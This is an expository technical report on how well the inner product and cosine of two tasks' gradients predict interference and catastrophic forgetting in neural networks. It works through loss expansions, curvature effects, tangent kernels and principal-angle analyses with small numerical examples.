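# Gradient similarity as an indicator of interference between learning objectives in neural networks

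## Shared weights and why learning one thing can damage another

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. Most networks have to learn many things using the same weights, so a change that improves a network at one task can make it worse at another. This is called interference. Researchers compute gradient similarity to estimate where interference will occur. It compares the directions in which two objectives would move the weights. When the directions oppose each other, researchers commonly expect progress on one objective to worsen performance on the other. This inference has solid mathematical support for a very short training step, but it is much less certain over the thousands of steps in a real training run.

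### Weights, loss and gradient

A network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits takes in pixel values and outputs ten scores, one for each digit. Each weight scales one of the signals passing through the network. Such a network may have tens of thousands of weights, while a language model has billions.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on some data. It is high when the answers are far from the right ones, and training lowers it. The gradient is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) of the loss's slopes, one slope for every weight. If the slope for some weight is 3, then raising that weight by a tiny amount raises the loss by three times that amount, and lowering the weight lowers the loss at the same rate. Gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, therefore moves every weight against its slope:

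new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the step size, or learning rate. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) treats it as a constant that a person picks before training. With a single weight θ and the loss θ², the slope at θ = 5 is 10. A step with η = 0.1 takes the weight to 4 and the loss from 25 to 16. A step with η = 1 takes the weight to −5, where the loss is 25 again, and a larger η increases the loss. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) warns more generally that small steps are slow and large ones may overshoot the minimum or diverge. The slope describes the loss only close to the present weights, so inferences from a gradient are most reliable for short steps.

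In practice, each training step almost always uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data, and follows the average gradient of the examples in it. This average is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, so two mini-batches from the same data will give somewhat different gradients.

Each example has its own loss and therefore its own gradient, called the per-example gradient. The loss on a set of examples is the average of their losses, so the gradient for the set is the average of the per-example gradients. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss this way for sets of questions that a language model has to answer. A per-task gradient is the average over a whole task or a mini-batch from it, and it can hide conflict between examples within the task. Suppose half the examples have a slope of 2 for some weight and the other half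 have a slope of −2. The per-task gradient is then zero for that weight, so the weight adds nothing to a comparison with another task's gradient, even though moving it in either direction helps one half of the examples and hurts the other.

### One set of weights for everything

A lookup table does not suffer from interference because each entry is stored separately, but it can't answer questions it does not already contain. A neural network can answer new questions because the weights it adjusted for old examples also operate on new ones. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of work on the problem, French (1999) attributes both this ability and the network's susceptibility to interference to its single set of shared weights.

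French's picture of what goes wrong is geometric. Think of all possible settings of the weights as a space, with each setting a point in it. A network that has learned a first set of patterns sits at a point that suits those patterns. Learning a second set moves it to another point, and if the new point is a bad one for the first set, the old learning is gone. Were the landscape smooth, a short move would do only a little damage. French thought it was not smooth, and wrote of "weight cliffs", places where even a small move wrecks what the network had learned before. (Anyone who wants to predict damage from a slope should find cliffs worrying.)

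Sharing weights also allows transfer, where training on one example improves performance on another, so removing the sharing to prevent interference would also remove this benefit. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, argue that the potential for transfer is greatest when two examples share the most weights, while the potential for interference is smallest when they share the fewest. Many of the remedies that researchers tried in the 1990s made the network's internal activity sparse, so that different inputs used different parts of it. This reduced forgetting, but according to French it also made the networks worse at generalising to new examples.

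Sharing weights does not make damage inevitable, and how much room the network has left also seems to matter. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on a mix of English and Spanish text, then trained them further on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. A model first trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. In a model first trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, every gain in Spanish made its English worse. The researchers attribute this to the second model being close to the limit of what its weights could store.

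### In sequence or together

Interference turns up in two situations, and evidence from one does not carry over automatically to the other.

In sequential training, a network learns one task and then another, without full access to the first task's data. Damage to the first task is then called forgetting. Marek and colleagues taught a language model with 2 million weights four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The order of the data alone can cause forgetting. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) used twenty versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. A network trained on all twenty in shuffled order reached an average accuracy of 0.89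 after five passes through the data. When the same network learned the tasks one at a time, its accuracy was 0.43 after five passes per task, lower than the 0.53 it reached after one.

The sequential case is common for language models because training an existing model further on something specific (fine-tuning) is much cheaper than starting again. Marek and colleagues note that the model may lose reasoning ability and safety behaviour in the process.

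What counts as forgetting depends on the measurement. The earliest studies checked whether the network still produced the old answers. French describes later work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn old material. They often found that a network which had apparently lost everything relearned it very quickly, though not all forgetting was so easy to reverse. The same distinction appears in language models. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports an experiment on made-up biographies in which a model was fine-tuned on new facts that were similar to only some of the old ones. Performance on the remaining old facts collapsed, then recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and later declined. Because the knowledge came back without rehearsal, it had evidently survived the collapse. Predicting that the loss on old facts will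 rise is therefore not the same as predicting that the model will no longer retain them.

In joint training, also called multi-task learning, a network trains on several tasks at the same time, most simply by minimising the sum of the task losses. This can cause negative transfer, where the network ends up worse at a task than if it had trained on that task alone. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, saw this when they trained an image classifier to detect one kind of object together with an unrelated one, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. Test accuracy on the main task was lower than for a network trained only on that task. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, describe similar trouble in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Some researchers in that field had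 resorted to training a separate network for each task and merging them afterwards.

Sequential training becomes close to joint training when examples of old tasks are mixed back in, a method called replay. In the experiment with four number tasks, Marek and colleagues also tried freezing a copy of the model before each new task, having the copy generate examples of the old tasks, and mixing those into the training. With this change, forgetting disappeared.

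### Comparing two gradients

The inner product of two vectors is the number obtained by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradient for task A is (3, 4). If the gradient for task B is (4, 3), the inner product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, which is positive, and the two gradients are nearly aligned. If the gradient for task B is (3, −4) instead, the inner product is 3×3 + 4×(−4) = −7. The gradients have the same sign for the first weight and opposite signs for the second, and the total is negative because the second term is larger in magnitude.

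Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. All three vectors here have length 5, so the cosines are 24/25 = 0.96 and −7/25 = −0.28. The cosine ranges from 1, for gradients that point in the same direction, through 0, for gradients at right angles, to −1, for gradients that point in opposite directions. Two gradients that involve entirely different weights, such as (3, 0) and (0, 4), always have a cosine of 0, as in the lookup table. Doubling one vector doubles the inner product but doesn't change the cosine. The inner product and the cosine always have the same sign, and researchers call a negative sign gradient conflict.

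A negative cosine similarity between the gradients of two objectives suggests that a training step for one will raise the loss on the other. Du and colleagues give an example with one weight θ, a main loss (θ − 10)² and a second loss θ². At θ = −20, the slopes of the two losses are −60 and −40, so the cosine is 1. One step on the second loss with learning rate η = 0.1 moves the weight to −16, and the main loss falls from 900 to 676. At θ = 5, the slopes are −10 and 10, so the cosine is −1. The same kind of step moves the weight to 4, and the main loss rises from 25 to 36. Only the value of the weight differs between the two cases, so gradient similarity describes two objectives at a particular point in training and can change sign as training goes on.

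The two-weight example also shows why it matters whether tasks are trained sequentially or jointly. Suppose the gradients conflict, with (3, 4) for task A and (3, −4) for task B. In sequential training, the network uses only B's gradient, and A's loss goes up. In joint training, it uses the sum, (6, 0), whose inner product with each gradient is 18, so a short step lowers both losses. If B's gradient is ten times longer, (30, −40), the cosine is still −0.28, but the sum is (33, −36). Its inner product with A's gradient is −45, so a short step raises A's loss. Yu and colleagues, who helped popularize the term "conflicting gradients", wrote that such gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They suspected real harm only when the conflict was combined with a large difference in gradient length and strong curvature.

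Conflicting gradients can even be a sign that joint training has finished. At the minimum of the sum of two smooth losses, the two gradients must cancel, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero. In Du and colleagues' one-weight example, the sum of the losses is lowest at θ = 5, where the cosine is −1.

Riemer and colleagues define interference between two examples as a negative inner product of their gradients, and *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) defines it in much the same way for tasks when steps are small. Under that definition, there is little point in asking whether a negative inner product predicts interference. In this report, "gradient conflict" means a negative inner product, and "interference" means an actual rise in the loss, which has to be measured.

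### How researchers came to look at gradients

Psychologists studied the problem first because many of them used neural networks as models of human memory in the 1980s. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the seventeen single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then on the seventeen that involve adding two. According to French, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% within ten, and to zero after fifteen. By contrast, people who learn one list of word pairs and then a competing one forget the first list gradually. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss and reported that none of the several changes he tried to the network solved the problem. For years afterwards, most research focused on the overlap between a network's internal responses to different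 inputs.

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers began to look for interference in individual training steps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato kept a few examples of each old task and used the angle between the old tasks' gradients and the proposed update to predict whether the update would raise the old tasks' losses. They then altered the update to prevent this, which started a separate line of work. In 2018, Riemer and colleagues extended the idea to pairs of single examples and to future learning, and Du and colleagues used it to decide when a second task was helping a first. In 2020, Yu and colleagues applied it to joint training on many tasks. By 2026, Yang and colleagues were using the inner product of gradients in language models to compare questions that a model already answers correctly with the ones it is about to learn.

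None of this settles how reliably the sign of the cosine between two gradients, measured at one step, predicts what happens to earlier learning. Du and colleagues, who built a method on gradient similarity, cautioned that it is a local quantity, so a negative cosine at one step does not guarantee that the main loss will diverge, or even that training will be slower than it would have been without the second task. Their caution concerned joint training, and forgetting may behave differently when tasks are learned in sequence.

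## What the inner product predicts about a single training step

When a network takes an extremely short gradient descent step on task B, the inner product of the gradients for tasks A and B determines whether the loss on task A rises or falls. For a step of ordinary length, the change in loss also depends on a curvature term, which can be large enough to reverse the direction that the inner product predicts.

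### Deriving the change in loss

The network's weights are θ, the loss on task A is LA, and the gradients of the task A and task B losses at θ are gA and gB. A step of size η on task B moves the weights from θ to θ − ηgB.

Take a single weight, number i. The step moves it by −η times the i-th entry of gB. The slope of LA in that weight is the i-th entry of gA, so the movement changes LA by roughly −η times the product of the two entries. Adding this up over all the weights gives

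change in LA ≈ −η (gA · gB)

To first order, A's loss falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. Yang and colleagues derive the same approximation for language models.

The approximation treats the slopes as fixed, which they are not. Moving weight j changes the slope in weight i, and the Hessian of LA, written HA, is the table of these rates, with a row and a column for every weight. To find how fast the slope of LA changes along B's step, multiply the entry in row i and column j by the i-th and j-th entries of gB, do this for the whole table, and add up the products. The usual shorthand for the result is gBᵀHAgB. If this number stays constant, the slope at the end of the step differs from the slope at the start by η times the number, and the average slope along the way differs by half of that. Multiplying by the step size η once more gives

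change in LA = −η (gA · gB) + (η²/2) (gBᵀHAgB)

The formula is exact for a quadratic loss, whose curvature is the same everywhere. For other smooth losses, replacing HA with a weighted average of the Hessians along the step, with the most weight near the start, makes it exact. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) uses this identity to measure how a training step changes the same loss that produced the step, but the identity also holds when the two losses differ.

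Most large networks are trained with optimizers such as Adam, which turn gradients into weight changes differently from plain gradient descent. *Gradient descent with generalized Newton's method* (2024) gives the expansion for any optimizer. The inner product is then between A's gradient and the optimizer's update, which under Adam is not B's raw gradient. The same paper argues that the second-order term is necessary, and that later terms are negligible at the small learning rates used for large models.

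### When the sign settles the outcome

Halving η halves the first term and quarters the second. So if the inner product is not zero, its sign correctly predicts whether a short enough step on B raises or lowers A's loss. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models on incorrect reasoning, includes a bound that shows how short is short enough. If the curvature of A's loss never exceeds K in any direction, the first-order estimate is wrong by at most ½Kη² times the squared length of gB. The sign is therefore correct whenever η is below 2|gA · gB| / (K‖gB‖²), where ‖gB‖ is the length of gB. The bound assumes the worst case, and K is hard to know for a large network, so the bound is more useful for explaining why the sign is reliable for short steps than for choosing η.

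For a quadratic loss there is an exact threshold. Setting the change in LA to zero and solving for η gives

η = 2 (gA · gB) / (gBᵀHAgB)

When both the inner product and the curvature are positive, a step on B lowers A's loss if η is below this threshold and raises it if η is above it. A's loss falls the most when η is half the threshold.

If A's loss curves upward along the step, a negative inner product predicts the step's effect on A more reliably than a positive one. The first-order and curvature terms are then both positive, so A's loss rises whatever the step size. A positive inner product guarantees a benefit only for short steps. If the inner product is zero, the curvature alone determines the change, so a step can raise A's loss even when the gradients are at right angles.

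This asymmetry disappears where the loss curves downward. Let A's loss be 1 − θ²/2, a hill with its top at zero, and let the single weight be 0.1. A's slope there is −0.1. If B's slope is 1, the inner product is −0.1, and a step of 0.1 on B raises A's loss from 0.995 to 1, as predicted. But a step of 0.5 moves the weight past the top to −0.4, and A's loss falls to 0.92. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found downward-curving directions in every language-model training run they examined, though the downward curvature was weaker than the strongest upward curvature.

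### A step that agrees with task A and still harms it

Two weights are enough to show a positive inner product going wrong. Let

LA = ½(θ1² + 100θ2²)

and put the network at θ = (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5. The gradient of A is (1, 0). Suppose the gradient of B is (1, 0.5). The inner product is 1 and the cosine is 0.89, which is close to full agreement.

The Hessian of A has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the curvature term uses 1×1² + 100×0.5² = 26. The threshold is 2/26, or about 0.077.

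| Step size η | A's loss, first-order estimate | A's actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.4913 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.4825 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

At η = 0.05 the step still lowers A's loss, though by only about a third of the estimate. At η = 0.1 it raises the loss. Moving θ1 from 1 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.095, but moving θ2 from 0 to −0.05 raises it by 0.125. Neither A's gradient nor the cosine reflects that increase, because both depend only on slopes, and at θ2 = 0 the loss has very strong curvature in the second weight but no slope.

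A step along A's own gradient, (1, 0), would avoid the steep direction and lower A's loss for any η below 2. The limit is 26 times lower for a step along B's gradient. If B's gradient were (0, 1), the cosine would be zero, and a step of 0.05 along it would raise A's loss from 0.5 to 0.625.

### How long real training steps are

Whether this matters in practice depends on how close real step sizes come to the threshold. There is good evidence for the case where A and B are the same loss. The threshold is then 2 divided by the curvature in the direction of the gradient. That curvature can't exceed λmax, the largest curvature in any direction, so a step size below 2/λmax always lowers a quadratic loss.

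Cai and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent at a fixed step size. The largest curvature tended to rise to about this limit of 2/η and then hover there, while the loss kept falling over long stretches. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) extended the finding to mini-batches, using image classifiers trained with plain gradient steps. The curvature of each mini-batch's loss, measured along that mini-batch's own gradient, settled on average near 2/η. At that value, the curvature term in the expansion raises the loss by η times the squared gradient length, which is as much as the first-order term lowers it. On average, then, curvature cancelled the entire first-order gain on the mini-batch used for each step.

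Cai and colleagues checked whether language models train this way too. They took models of up to 787 million weights at various points in training, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, and simulated further training at multiples of the real learning rate. In one run, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Training near the edge was common, but it disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, for example after the usual decay late in training, and when batches were small.

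Neither study measured one task's curvature along another task's gradient, which is needed to calculate the threshold for interference. Task A's loss could be fairly flat in the directions of B's updates. But if steps are often about as long as B's own loss allows, it would be surprising if A's curvature term were usually negligible. The cautious option is to take a trial step and measure the change in A's loss, as Liu, Davison and Johns (2019) do in *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning*.

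### Inner product and cosine

The inner product equals the two gradient lengths multiplied by the cosine, so the first-order change can also be written

change in LA ≈ −η × ‖gA‖ × ‖gB‖ × cosine

The inner product predicts how much the loss changes. The cosine gives only the direction, and ranking tasks by cosine can produce the wrong order. Let A's gradient be (3, 4) and η be 0.001. A task with gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with A, and a step on it lowers A's loss by about 0.024. A task with gradient (40, −20) has a cosine of only 0.18, but a step on it lowers A's loss by about 0.04. (The longer gradient also makes the estimate less trustworthy, because the curvature term grows with the square of its length.)

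There are still reasons to prefer the cosine. *GRACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects training data for models that write out their reasoning. It scores each reasoning step by how well its gradient aligns with the gradient of the final answer and with the gradients of earlier steps. It starts from the formula above but discards the gradients' lengths, because step lengths and gradient scales vary substantially between pieces of reasoning, and the longest gradients would have dominated the scores. Training on the best-scoring 20% of the data gave an average of 108.8% of the performance from training on all of it, compared with 101.4% for a random 20%. That is a fair result for a selection method but only weak support for the formula, because the scores came from a proxy for the gradients that takes little compute.

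Gradient lengths matter again when a network trains on both tasks at the same time. The update is then −η(gA + gB), and the first-order change in A's loss is −η(‖gA‖² + gA · gB). The first term always lowers A's loss, so the loss rises only if the cosine is below −‖gA‖/‖gB‖, which is impossible if A's gradient is the longer of the two. A negative cosine by itself therefore means only that a short joint step lowers A's loss less than a step on A alone with the same η would.

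### Averages over examples

Because a set's gradient is an average over its examples, the inner product between two sets is an average over all pairs, with one example from each set. The average can therefore be positive even when a step on one task raises the loss on some of the other task's examples. Suppose task A has ten examples, and the inner products of their gradients with gB are 2 for nine of them and −8 for the tenth. The average is 1, so a step of 0.01 on B lowers A's loss by 0.01, which looks like transfer, but it raises the tenth example's loss by 0.08.

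An example in the training batch is partly protected from a rise in its loss, because the batch gradient includes the example's own gradient. In a batch of 128, the inner product between the example's gradient and the batch gradient includes 1/128 of the squared length of the example's gradient, which is never negative. The example's loss can rise in a short step only if the other 127 gradients together contribute a negative amount large enough to outweigh this term. For an old example that is no longer in the training data, the inner product has no such term.

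*Learning from Mistakes* uses the drop in an example's loss as a sign of how well its gradient agrees with the training direction, and gives more weight to examples whose loss is falling slowly. The proof covers a single step, but the method measures the drop over a whole pass through the data, which is about 56 steps for its 7,200 mathematics examples in batches of 128. The method improved most of the scores the paper reports, but that does not show that a slowly falling loss reflected poor gradient agreement.

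### Transfer and interference defined by sign

Riemer and colleagues built the first-order result into their definitions, calling a positive inner product between two examples' gradients transfer and a negative one interference. They take transfer to mean that learning either example once improves performance on the other, and interference to mean that it damages performance on the other.

The effect of a step on one objective's loss is symmetric to first order, since gA · gB and gB · gA are the same number, but curvature breaks this symmetry. In the two-weight example, suppose B's loss is θ1 + 0.5θ2 near the current point, which gives B the required gradient of (1, 0.5). A step of 0.1 on A moves the weights from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0) and lowers B's loss from 1 to 0.9. A step of 0.1 on B raises A's loss from 0.5 to 0.53. The definition counts this pair as transfer in both directions, but at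 this step size the step on B interferes with A.

Riemer and colleagues wanted to optimize the inner product. Their ideal training objective is the sum of the two losses minus a multiple of the inner product, which favours weights at which the examples' gradients agree. A quantity that is accurate for short steps may be good enough for that purpose, but it is not good enough for recording what actually happened to a network.

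### A rule for using a second task

Du and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether an auxiliary task helps with one main task. In their one-weight example, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ², so the two slopes have opposite signs exactly when θ is between the minima at 0 and 10.

The expansion is exact here because both losses are quadratic. At θ = −20, a step on the auxiliary loss changes the main loss by −2400η + 1600η², so it lowers the main loss for any η below 1.5. At θ = 5, the change is 100η + 100η², so the step raises the main loss at every step size.

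Their rule adds the auxiliary gradient to the main gradient when the cosine is zero or positive, and uses the main gradient alone otherwise. A network whose weight starts at −20 uses both gradients until the weight passes 0, then continues to 10 on the main gradient. Without the rule, it would stop at 5, the minimum of the sum. The rule is stricter than a single step requires. At θ = 2, the main slope is −16 and the auxiliary slope is 4, so a short step on the sum still lowers the main loss, though more slowly. The auxiliary task halts progress altogether only at θ = 5.

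A second version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine when the cosine is positive and drops that gradient when the cosine is negative. Du and colleagues prove that this version converges on the main task if the steps are small enough. The inner product between the combined update and the main gradient equals the squared length of the main gradient plus a nonnegative term, so every sufficiently short step lowers the main loss until the main gradient is zero. They state the result as convergence to a local minimum, but their argument establishes only convergence to a point with zero gradient, which could also be a saddle. They state that analogous guarantees hold for the simpler on-or-off rule, which they preferred for most experiments because the sign of a cosine is easier to estimate from noisy mini-batches than its value.

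The result applies even if the auxiliary update is not the gradient of any loss, as with some reinforcement-learning methods. A further proposition extends it to networks where each task has some weights of its own. Another shows that the combined update may not be the gradient of any loss. In the counterexample, the auxiliary task agrees with the main one inside a small square and is flat everywhere else. Adding up the combined update along a path through the square gives a different total from adding it up along a path around the square between the same two points. If the update were the gradient of a loss, the total would depend only on the endpoints.

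The propositions do not cover the speed of training. With a main loss of θ1² + θ2² and an auxiliary loss centred on (1, 1), the rule got the main loss below 0.1 faster than training on the main task alone. Simply adding the gradients cannot reach that level, because the summed loss is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where the main loss is 0.5. The rule can also slow training, as a second constructed example shows. The main loss is a bowl where θ1 is negative and a nearly flat plateau with a narrow pit at the origin where θ1 is positive, and the auxiliary task pulls towards the plateau. At a distance of 1.5 from the origin, the bowl has a loss of 2.25 and a slope of 3, while the plateau has a loss of 0.99 and a slope of 0.07. The rule permits crossing to the plateau because doing so lowers the main loss, but training then becomes very slow because the slope there is so small.

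A high cosine also does not mean that an auxiliary task is valuable. Du and colleagues point out that at a cosine of exactly 1, adding the auxiliary gradient has the same effect as raising the learning rate on the main task. They attribute most of the benefit of a second task to the part of its gradient that is not aligned with the main task's gradient, which may teach the network features the main task can use later. The inner product does not measure this benefit.

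Their own objection to the rule is that a step that raises the main loss could still be useful, because it might move the network out of a poor minimum, or off a plateau and into a steep valley. They suspected that this is rare in networks with far more weights than needed, because such networks have few bad minima, but they did not test this hypothesis.

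## Why the prediction weakens over many steps

Training on task B usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients of both tasks change along the way. The sign of their inner product can flip within a few steps even when the tasks' inputs are just as similar, because the inner product also depends on the network's current errors. If the network has already learned task A completely, A's gradient is zero, so the inner product is zero whatever task B is, and the forgetting that follows comes mostly from the curvature of A's loss.

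### Output errors and the tangent kernel

Take a network with a single output f(x) and the loss ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the right answer. The output error is e = f(x) − y. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the error times the gradient of the output. For one example from each task, the inner product of the two loss gradients is therefore

gA · gB = eA × k(xA, xB) × eB

Here k(xA, xB), called the tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on the two inputs. In *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity*, Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues (2022) show that a step of size η on B's example changes the output on A's example by about −η × k(xA, xB) × eB. The correct answers affect the errors but do not appear in the kernel.

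With several outputs, as in classification, the errors are vectors. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, they are the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The kernel becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair of outputs, but the product has the same form.

Suppose the kernel is 0.8 and the output on B's example is too low by 1, so eB = −1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on B raises the output on A's example by 0.08, whether or not that reduces the error on A's example.

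| Error on A before the step | Inner product | Error on A after the step | A's loss before | A's loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.0162 |
| −0.1 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.0032 |

The inputs are equally similar in every row. The step raises A's loss if the output on A was slightly too high and lowers it if the output was slightly too low. In the last row, A's loss rises even though the inner product is zero.

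A small inner product between two loss gradients can mean that the two inputs have little in common, or that the network already gets one of them right. Szolnoky and colleagues point out that loss gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, while the gradients of the outputs do not shrink in the same way. Late in training on A, the sign of the inner product with a single old example may reflect only whether a tiny remaining error is positive or negative.

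### The same product inside a layer

A linear layer multiplies its input activations, a vector a, by a matrix of weights. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, works out how the loss responds to each of the layer's outputs. These slopes form a vector δ, the backpropagated error. The slope for the weight connecting input j to output i is δi × aj. Multiplying the slopes of two examples weight by weight and adding up the results gives

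layer's share of gA · gB = (aA · aB) × (δA · δB)

Suppose A has activations (1, 2) and backpropagated errors (0.5, −0.5), while B has activations (2, 1) and errors (−1, 0). The inner product of the activations is 4 and that of the errors is −0.5, so the layer contributes 4 × −0.5 = −2 to the inner product of the two gradients. If either pair of vectors were at right angles, the layer would contribute nothing, however similar the other pair was.

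The inner product for the whole network is the sum of the layers' shares, so two examples can conflict in one layer and agree in another. If a layer's inputs come from ReLU units, which never output a negative number, the inner product of those inputs, aA · aB, can't be negative, and the sign of the layer's share depends only on the errors. In a language model, an example passes through each layer once for every token, so each layer's share is a sum over all pairs of token positions.

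### Training on B until the network has learned it

Now keep the kernel fixed and train on B's example to the end. Every step moves the weights along the gradient of the output on xB, so the total movement is some multiple c of that gradient. The output on B changes by c × k(xB, xB). It has to change by −eB to reach the right answer, so c = −eB / k(xB, xB), and

change in f(xA) = −eB × k(xA, xB) / k(xB, xB)

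If k(xB, xB) is 1, the output on A rises by 0.8 in total. An initial error of 0.1 becomes 0.9, and A's loss rises from 0.005 to 0.405. An initial error of −0.1 becomes 0.7, and the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.245. In the second case, the inner product is positive at the start. With a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers A's loss, but the second pushes the output past the right answer and the inner product turns negative. After the third step, A's loss is 0.0068, higher than at the start. The network needs 44 steps to remove 99% of B's error.

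For many examples the formula has the same shape. Let KAB be the table of kernel values between A's inputs and B's inputs, and KBB the table for B's inputs among themselves. If gradient descent fits B exactly, then

change in A's outputs = KAB × KBB⁻¹ × (B's right answers − B's current outputs)

This formula does not include A's errors either. It gives how far the outputs on A move, but A's errors determine whether that movement is harmful. If the network had already learned A, any movement is harmful.

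### How two tasks overlap

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general account of forgetting in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. They assumed a fixed kernel, which is a good approximation for extremely wide networks, and defined forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the network's outputs on the old task's test inputs.

Their formula starts from a table of output gradients for task A, with one row per input. A standard decomposition splits the table into directions in weight space, each with a number for how strongly A's outputs respond to movement along it. Doing the same for task B gives a second set of directions, and the overlap matrix contains the inner products between the two sets. To calculate the change in A's outputs, the formula converts what the network still has to learn on B into movement along B's directions.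 It then uses the overlap matrix to find how much of that movement lies along each of A's directions, and scales each part by how strongly A's outputs respond.

If the network has nothing left to learn from task B, training on B doesn't change the weights and so causes no forgetting, even if the tasks overlap completely. With several later tasks, their contributions to the drift add up before the sum is squared, so one of these tasks can undo drift caused by a previous one.

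The overlap matrix contains no information about the correct answers. Its singular values, which summarise the size of the overlap, are the cosines of the principal angles between the tasks. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any of A's directions and any of B's. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to those already chosen. Unlike the cosine between two loss gradients, these cosines are never negative. They measure how much a change made for B can affect A.

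Doan and colleagues derived an upper bound on forgetting from the smallest angle and concluded that the risk of forgetting is higher when tasks are better aligned. They then trained networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks with rotated images. The networks lost less accuracy on task 1 when the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix between tasks 1 and 15 was smaller. This supports the theory, but the comparison included training methods designed to reduce the overlap, so the runs differed in more than the eigenvalue.

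### Why partial similarity can be worst

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) disputed the conclusion about alignment. They studied linear models with more weights than any single task has independent examples, so many weight settings fit each task perfectly. Gradient descent on a new task ends at the perfect fit closest to where it began. They also assumed that at least one weight setting fits all the tasks perfectly. Under that assumption, learning a new task never moves the weights further from a shared solution, but it can still raise the loss on an old task.

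Evron and colleagues proved that when two tasks are each learned once, forgetting is zero for every possible set of correct answers if and only if all the principal angles between the tasks are 0° or 90°. The worst forgetting occurs at angles in between.

A model with one input of length 1 for each task shows why. Let θ be the angle between the two inputs, and let the shared solution have length at most 1. After the model fits A, its error on B comes only from the part of B's input perpendicular to A's, so the error is at most sin θ. Correcting that error changes the output on A by cos θ times the error. The squared error on A is therefore at most (sin θ × cos θ)², which is 0.03 at 10°, 0.25 at 45° and 0.03 again at 80°. This bound is small for similar tasks because fitting A leaves little to learn on B, and small for dissimilar tasks because the kernel is small.

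Doan and colleagues' bound misses this trade-off because it combines the smallest angle with everything that remains to be learned, including the parts that lie in other directions. Evron and colleagues gave a case in which task B contains task A's only example plus one new example at right angles to it. Forgetting is zero, but the bound allows up to 1/4. The two groups' exact formulas agree up to a scaling factor, so the dispute is about the bound and the conclusion Doan and colleagues drew from it.

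If the model alternates between the two tasks for ten rounds, the worst possible squared error on A is about 0.017 at 10° and less than 0.000001 at 45°. When the tasks are nearly aligned, the model forgets less at first but takes much longer to reach a solution that works for both.

A long sequence of tasks can cause much more forgetting than a pair. Evron and colleagues constructed a sequence in which each task differs only slightly from the one before. Each fit moves the weights very little, but the last task is almost at right angles to the many tasks near the start, and average forgetting approaches the maximum possible. Comparing each new task only with the previous one would give almost no warning. If the model revisits the tasks in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting always falls towards zero.

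Evron and colleagues' theorem assumes that the tasks share a solution. It therefore excludes pairs with identical inputs and contradictory answers, which have a principal angle of 0° even though learning the second task would wipe out the first. Evron and colleagues left incompatible tasks to future work. Principal angles alone can't replace gradient conflict, which is often a sign of this kind of disagreement.

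### When task A is at its minimum

Once the network has minimised A's loss, gA = 0. The first-order term in the single-step expansion disappears, and for a total change of weights Δθ,

forgetting ≈ ½ Δθᵀ HA Δθ

The loss from the earlier two-weight example, LA = ½(θ1² + 100θ2²), has its minimum at (0, 0). A's gradient is zero there, so its inner product with any B gradient is also zero. If B's gradient is (1, 0.5), a step of 0.1 on B moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.05) and raises A's loss from 0 to 0.13. The opposite gradient raises it by the same amount. If B's gradient is (1, 0), the same step size raises A's loss only to 0.005. So at A's minimum, the inner product is the same for a harmful task as for a nearly harmless one.

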